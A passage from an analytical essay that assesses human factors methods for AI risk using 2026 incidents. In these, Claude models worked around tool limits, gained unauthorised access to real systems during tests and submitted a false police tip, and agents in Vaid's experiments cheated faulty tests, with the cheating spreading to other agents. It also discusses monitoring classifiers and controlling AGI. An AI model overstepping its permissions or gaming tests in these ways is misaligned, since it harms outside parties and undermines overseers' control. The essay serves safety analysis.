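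Stanton took the strictest position, asking why anyone should take a profession seriously if it had no idea whether its methods were reliable or valid. Read thought it could be wrong to hold a method for understanding a complex system to the same standard as one for measuring something like fatigue. Read's view is reasonable when an analysis is meant to start a discussion among designers, but less convincing when researchers publish counts of risks by category, as they did for MILTON, because readers will treat those counts as measurements.

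Salmon defended validity but doubted that reliability always matters. In Salmon's experience, a frontline worker, a manager and a regulator produce entirely different analyses, which together are more comprehensive than any one alone. Low agreement can mean that each person knows something the others don't, or that the method gives so little guidance that they are guessing, and a reliability score can't show which explanation is correct.

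They also disagreed about prediction. EAST and STAMP produce static models, which can't simulate how a system will behave after a change. Salmon thought the methods could still predict the kinds of behaviour a system might exhibit, though not when or where, and wanted to combine them with computer simulations. Read worried that precise predictions would give people a false sense of security. Stanton thought researchers shouldn't make predictions with methods they can't validate.

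Five of the seven saw a gap between research and practice. Practitioners often keep to older methods such as root cause analysis, partly because the newer ones are difficult and slow, while journals now sometimes reject studies that use the older ones. Guy Walker blamed clients who don't value the research. Stanton said there was no gap in his own consulting work, and thought practitioners needed a doctorate before applying HFE. If he is right about the doctorate, few AI companies could use these methods without hiring specialists.

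The tests take a lot of work. Participants have to do a long analysis twice, experts have to write a standard, and Salmon mentions one study whose data took well over six months to analyse.

### Do several methods together find more?

The group responds to doubts about any single method by using several, an approach that Salmon and Read have called many-model thinking. The idea is that different methods miss different risks. However, most of the evidence for this approach concerns combining analysts rather than methods.

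*Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, compared participants' Net-HARMS results with an expert analysis written by Dallat and Salmon. Individuals did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's results. Subject matter experts also judged that some of the "false alarms" might be credible risks. The participants may therefore have done better than the comparison suggests, and the expert analysis is a weaker standard because it appears to have missed some risks. Everyone in the study used Net-HARMS, so the result supports using more analysts but doesn't show whether adding methods would help.

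Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) did combine methods in *Predicting pilot error*. Analysts used four techniques to predict the mistakes that a cockpit's design would cause during approach and landing. The pooled predictions from several analysts and methods were more successful than three of the techniques used alone, but no better than the fourth, the Human Error Template, which was also the most accurate single method. Stanton and colleagues still recommended a toolkit of methods, which makes sense for an analyst who doesn't know which method would do as well alone.

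Pooling adds false alarms as well as hits. Ana and Ben's combined list has four more of each than either list alone. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that "aggregating noise produces more of it". Pooling is worthwhile if a missed risk could kill people and a false alarm takes only an afternoon to dismiss. It is less attractive when the list already has 363 unrated entries.

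The AGI findings call for extra caution because a single team applied both of the methods used on the Executor. Having a second team apply one method would probably add more than having the same team apply a second method.

### Checking an analysis of something imaginary

All the validity tests above compared an analysis with something outside it, such as an expert's list. An AGI traffic manager has no accident record to compare with, and the system description is invented. In the published studies, the same researchers built the model, found the risks and reviewed them. McLean and colleagues reply that no experts on such systems exist, which reasonably explains why they had no expert standard. A panel assembled to write one would also be judging an invented system, perhaps after reading the same books on AI risk.

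However, this defence applies only to validity. Researchers could test reliability now, without an AGI or experts on AGI, by giving MILTON's written description to three separate teams and comparing their networks and risks. If all three teams found that MILTON might leave human control when its goals failed to reach its operators, the finding would at least not be one team's invention. Other teams could start with only the four goals and write their own descriptions of MILTON, to test how much the results depend on the invented world.

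### A test against real incidents

Capable AI agents now make a test of validity possible as well, because they leave logs and their developers report some incidents, such as the one that led OpenAI to pause a training run in August 2026. Researchers could run the test in four steps:

1. Several independent teams receive the same description of a company's agents and safeguards.
2. Some teams use STPA, some use EAST-BL, and some simply discuss the risks for the same number of hours.
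3. Each team submits its list, and the organisers fix rules for what will count as a match.
4. A year later, judges who don't know which method produced which list compare the lists with the company's incidents and near misses.

The third step would already give a reliability score. The discussion groups are needed to tell whether the methods found anything that experienced engineers would have missed. The 22 unsafe control actions that Carlucci and colleagues identified for a coding agent could serve as one of the lists straight away.

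The matching rules would have to be strict, because an entry such as "The agent exceeds its permissions" would match a large share of all incidents without helping anyone prevent them. A useful entry would specify which permission the agent exceeds, which safeguard fails to stop it, and why.

From a year of records, the judges could identify hits and misses but confirm few false alarms, since a risk that hasn't happened yet may still be real. This matters most for rare catastrophes. The judges would also need the company's internal records, because a developer publishes only the incidents it noticed and chose to disclose.

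A quicker version would use past incidents and give teams only documents from before each one. Leveson's fertiliser plant comparison worked this way. The organisers would have to exclude analysts who had heard about the incident, and any language model whose training data included reports of it.

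## What the methods miss in a highly capable agent

AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 that could be used in such a test. They also expose weaknesses in the methods, and these weaknesses have little to do with reliability. In 2023, Stanton suggested that the risks of an AGI would depend on its intelligence and its connections to other systems. EAST, WDA and STPA describe the connections in detail, but an analyst using them would draw the same box for a highly intelligent agent as for a mediocre one.

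### An agent that finds another route

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took during tests and everyday work at the company, although nobody had wanted them to:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
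- It used URL shortening services, which replace a long web address with a short one, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to a summary on a Korean software forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when the model can't finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

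EAST-BL has trouble with persistence because it breaks links the analyst has already drawn, while a model that works around an obstacle adds a new one. An analyst would draw a link from the fetch tool to the model, ask what happens if a page doesn't arrive, and naturally answer that the task remains unfinished. In the URL shortener cases, the model instead responded to the limit by making a connection that was unlikely to be on anyone's diagram.

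An analyst could reverse the rule and ask what would happen if each missing link appeared. MILTON's social network could have 1,056 links between its 33 agents, and the study reports 546, which leaves 510 to consider. Each outside service that MILTON might discover would add up to 66 more, and nobody can list all the services in advance.

However, a designer may not need to predict how a model will get around its limits, because some controls work whichever method it tries. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into permitted and suspicious ones. It looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access, blocks the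 suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An HFE analyst could have recommended either measure without a theory of the model's goals.

Both measures have limits. A company can't fully test how a model handles live websites without giving it web access, and a classifier only helps if it detects the suspicious action. The Korean summary reports that Anthropic thinks it could also have avoided some failures by giving clearer instructions that specified the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But people give models vague tasks every day, so the company can't rely on clear instructions after release.

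Another case suggests how much a system description leaves out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

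A good systems analysis could have warned that this was possible in any of the 43 runs, but it couldn't have predicted the proportion or explained why it happened in nine runs and not in the other 34. The analyst would need evidence about the model to do that.

None of these cases shows an AI secretly pursuing a long-term goal of its own. A model that works around an obstacle to finish its assigned task is a simpler problem, and the controls above suit it fairly well. They are less certain to stop an agent that recognises the classifier and plans around it.

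### Failures that happen together

An agent that looks for a way around one control may also find a way around two. MILTON's analysts broke links one at a time. The task network has 15 links, which gives 15 single failures. The number of pairs is

15 × 14 / 2 = 105

Each of the 15 links can work or fail, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible states. One state has no failures, which leaves 32,767 possible sets of failures. At an hour per set, an analyst could cover the single failures in two days and the pairs in under three weeks, but covering every set would take about 16 years.

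Even these figures are low, because each link carries several messages. Each of the 141 task risks involves one missing message, and 141 messages form 9,870 pairs. The large number of pairs helps explain why analysts test breaks one at a time.

The omission matters most where a system has a backup. Suppose the controllers can learn about a series of crashes from either MILTON or the police, and each source is unavailable one day in 100. An analyst who breaks one link at a time may rate both failures as minor, because the other source still works. If the failures are independent, the controllers lose both sources one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If both sources depend on the same data centre, they could lose both on closer to one day in 100. And if MILTON were trying to hide the crashes and could interfere with both sources, it would do so on the days when crashes happened, so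 the record of accidental failures would be of little use for estimating the risk.

Analysts can avoid checking every combination by starting from the outcome they fear. Users of fault trees look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest sets of failures that would produce that outcome. If three of the 15 links could carry news of crashes to the controllers, the analyst can examine the failure of those three and ignore the other 454 possible triples. Salmon and Lenne worked backwards in a similar way in their level-crossing study. Stanton and Harvey suggested extending the broken-links method to several failures at once, and analysts already use Net-HARMS to look for interacting risks. Carden proposed in 2023 that computers, including AI systems, could handle the volume of analysis.

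Working backwards is useful for outcomes that somebody has already thought of, but less so for harmful combinations of things that each work as intended. In the URL shortener cases, the shortening service did what its makers built it to do, and as far as anyone has reported, the fetch tool did too. A cut set contains only failures, so an analyst would have to describe the fetch tool's limits as having failed, which is easier to do after the event.

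Adding detail to the model also makes the problem worse, because the analyst has more combinations to check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* kept its model of a generic AI company coarse because a full model of monitoring, code review, access control and incident response would have been too dense to use. Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory rather than exhaustive. A coarse model leaves fewer combinations to check, but it may hide the important one within a single component.

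### A diagram of a system that keeps changing

McLean, who led the MILTON study, wrote in 2023 that most of the field's methods are static and that its systems methods are slow, so an AGI that learns and improves quickly could outpace them. McLean and Salmon both wanted to add computer simulations, such as system dynamics and agent-based models.

System dynamics represents a system as quantities that accumulate and drain away, like water in a bath. Suppose an AI company's coding agents produce 100 changes in the first week and 10% more each week after that, and its reviewers can check 120 a week. The model needs one equation:

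backlog this week = backlog last week + new changes − changes reviewed

There is no review backlog for the first two weeks. In the third, the agents produce 121 changes and one has to wait. By the end of the tenth week, 424 are waiting, which is three and a half weeks' work for the reviewers. A diagram of who reviews whose code would be identical in the first week and the tenth, so a static analysis could easily miss the problem. A fuller model could include the reviewers' response, such as spending less time on each change as the queue grows.

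An agent-based model instead gives each simulated individual its own rules and lets the individuals interact. HFE researchers have tried this with machines on a small scale. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) simulated four agents exploring a maze, as an abstract version of a security patrol or military search. Each agent follows the wall, as a person might by keeping one hand on it. Specialised agents can collect the red patches that trap the others.

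These techniques deal well with the complaint that the methods are static, but they help much less with a highly capable agent, because the modeller has to specify how each agent behaves. A rule such as "keep your left hand on the wall" is complete for a robot in a maze, but no one has a rule like that for MILTON. If someone wrote one, the simulation would show only the consequences of that guess. The economic model of the AGI race in McLean and colleagues' 2021 review avoided this difficulty because it modelled the developers' incentives.

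Simulating the people around an AGI is therefore more promising than simulating the AGI itself. Reviewers, managers and regulators have habits that researchers can observe and include in a simulation. Researchers can run the AI itself instead of simulating it, at least with today's systems.

One simpler way to deal with change is to list change itself as a hazard, as Carlucci and colleagues did. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards no longer match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding constraint is that the safeguards must be adequate at all times. The company could check this whenever it updates the model, without redrawing the whole control structure.

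Carden expected AI to become general step by step, which would let analysts assess each new ability as it appeared, along with its interactions with the rest of the system. Stanton recommended ordinary change management, which involves assessing the risks of a change, monitoring it, and keeping a way to reverse it. Both suggestions depend on people noticing each step. If a model has a new ability for months before anyone notices, the company won't know there is a change to assess or reverse.

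### Many agents in place of one

MILTON and the Executor are each a single AGI surrounded by people and ordinary machines. In 2026, developers began to deploy large groups of AI agents that read and build on one another's work. McLean had already wondered whether current theories of teamwork suited teams that mix people and machines. In these new groups, most or all members can be machines.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School tested whether cheating spreads in such groups. The 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Vaid fixed the design and main measure of each experiment in writing before running it.

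Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. For example, a test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code would return 4 and fail. An agent could pass by adding a special case that returns 5 for exactly that input, but the instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, where code was automatically labeled as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

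| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

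The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The 94% could also be misleading by itself, since agents were more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating was easy. But the result was similar when Vaid planted the accepted cheats. 44% of agents cheated with no accepted cheat in the record, and 96% cheated with one.

The reviewer's result is the most worrying for anyone designing controls. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and still showed later agents how to pass. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheat there, 59 cheated.

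Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first of two problems, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later, 30% cheated, or 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

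The planted cheater probably caused less of this than the design suggests. The sample sizes imply that the 11% is about 84 agents across four networks. The four planted cheaters had only 24 neighbours between them, so most of the early cheats can't have been copies of theirs. Vaid ran another experiment to see why agents cheated before any neighbour had. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of them cheated, compared with none when the record was empty, so seeing honest failure apparently created some pressure to cheat by itself.

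None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, although the network design was the same. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem.

Network methods should suit this case better than they suit MILTON's, because each agent's behaviour depends on whose work it can see, and an analyst using EAST would map who can see whose work. By applying the broken-links rule, the analyst would also immediately find one of the dangers, which is that more agents cheat if the honest agents' warnings don't arrive.

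The usual measures would have been little help. In half of Vaid's designs, the agents sat on a regular grid that wrapped around at the edges, so all of them, including the cheater, had the same centrality scores. The standard deviation would be zero, and under the MILTON team's rule all 256 agents would count as "key". The network's density would be 6/255, or about 0.02, which an analyst might interpret as loose coupling and therefore slow spread. On the first problem, cheating still reached 26% of agents in these networks, compared with 34% in networks with randomly shuffled links. The study had too few networks to establish whether that difference was real.

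Agents here also cheated less when they had less information, contrary to the rule's assumption that missing information is harmful. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that code passing the visible tests was accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that didn't see that sentence and had an empty record, four cheated.

STPA fits these results well, even though McLean doubted that hierarchical methods such as STAMP would suit future systems, which he expected to be networks. The 256 agents had no hierarchy among themselves, but in the smaller teams an automatic checker stood above the agents and had one control action, accepting code. It accepted code when doing so was harmful, which is one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. A warning that arrives after acceptance is another type, an action that comes too late. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden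 tests and that warnings reach the team before acceptance, both of which could be written as STPA safety constraints.

Replacing the agents can completely change the outcome without changing any box or link in a diagram, so the differences between models would not have been predicted from any diagram. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while the model used for most of the experiments nearly always cheated. Vaid also cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

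In 2023, Burns asked what an AGI would learn and from whom, and expected it to learn from people. In Vaid's teams, the agents learned to cheat from each other, through working links. An analyst using network methods on groups of agents should ask what harmful things each link could carry, then run the actual models to see how readily they pick up those things. The analyst can't run an imaginary AGI, which is the main reason the methods are more useful for groups of existing agents.

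### Too fast to stop, too hard to follow

Hancock's *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions* (2022) presents a more basic challenge. According to *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021), a commentary that appeared online before the journal issue, Hancock argues that autonomous agents are moving towards true independence in the near future. This brings great promise but also existential threats, so he suggests ways to prepare for problematic actions. Salmon's *controlling the demon* (2022), a two-page commentary also responding to Hancock, refers in its subtitle to "the urgent need for controls".

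A year later, Hancock, who expected an AGI to overcome any limits people placed on it, wrote that its victory might take attoseconds, far less time than people need to act.

Hancock's attosecond figure is rhetorical. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, and one tick of a 3 GHz processor lasts about 330 million of them. The underlying point still holds, because software that acts in a few thousandths of a second is already too fast for a person to interrupt.

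Speed alone is the easier problem, because a fast, simple device can make the urgent decision, as at the motorway ramp. Anthropic's classifier does something similar. Many of the actions people fear from an AGI would also take time, since even an AGI that plans in milliseconds has to wait for factories, elections or deliveries.

Lack of understanding is harder to address through engineering. Read doubted that people could directly control or monitor a superintelligent AGI that designed its own interfaces, and thought many traditional HFE concepts could become redundant. Much of a conventional analysis assumes an operator who can recognise from a display that something is wrong. That assumption is weak if the AGI also chooses what the display shows, as with the misleading report about the flooded underpass.

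Read instead proposed drawing on sociotechnical theory, particularly joint optimisation, which means designing the social arrangements and the technology together. Laws and public bodies would develop along with the AGI instead of forcing it into old procedures. This is a sensible goal, but it doesn't give analysts a procedure to follow. Read also named the pace of AI development as a difficulty.

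Barrett and colleagues went further and raised the possibility that nobody could build an effective control structure for an AGI. Leveson's theory gives their doubt some support, because people may be unable to form an adequate process model of an agent much more capable than themselves.

However, a controller only needs a model good enough to enforce a particular constraint. The device on the motorway ramp can detect a queue without a complete model of the traffic AGI. A control like this can work on an agent of any intelligence, as long as people can define the danger, measure it, and keep the agent from tampering with the device.

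Those conditions are plausible for a queue of cars, but much less so for MILTON's imagined campaign to turn the public against human drivers. No instrument can distinguish an illegitimate change in public opinion from a legitimate one, and the AGI would work through people who were free to agree with it. Barrett and colleagues' doubt is therefore most serious for AGIs that act by persuading people, or whose harms nobody can define in advance.

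If an analyst can't find a workable safeguard for some of an AGI's control actions, the analysis is still useful because it gives the road authority a reason not to let the AGI take those actions. Hancock would reply that the authority might soon lose the power to make that decision.

### What a test of the model alone would miss

In 2023, Carden criticized researchers for neglecting the hazards of the early stages of AGI development. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 all happened during testing or internal use. Many of their causes were in the arrangements around the models, which HFE methods are best at analyzing.

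Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

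Leveson expects problems like this where two controllers share responsibility. An STPA analyst would have listed "disconnect the test environment from the internet" as a control action and asked which company was responsible for it and how either would know it had been done. Testing the model can show that Claude is able to break into a system, and may show whether it stops when it realises the system is real, but it can't show that each company may have thought the other had disconnected the test environment.

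The feedback was also poor. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and staff discovered these in August only because they were assembling material to share with METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, a break-in that had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them with Claude, and found no other cases as severe.

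A less serious case also illustrates conflicting goals. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. An analyst using WDA would have put "cover a wide variety of real webpages" and "don't affect anyone outside the company" on the same level of the hierarchy. Seeing them together, the analyst would have had an obvious reason to ask what the model should do on pages with forms. The model was wrong to submit the form, but whoever designed the assignment had created the conflict.

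The task also needed someone with the authority to decide which outside websites a model could use, and to withdraw that permission. Carlucci and colleagues found no one named as responsible for decisions about access to sensitive resources in the public documents they examined. Anthropic may have assigned that responsibility internally, but an outside test of Haiku's behaviour couldn't have shown whether it had.

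CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. An analyst who had included the website owners as agents in the network would have had to ask, before the task ran, how those owners would find out that a submission was false.
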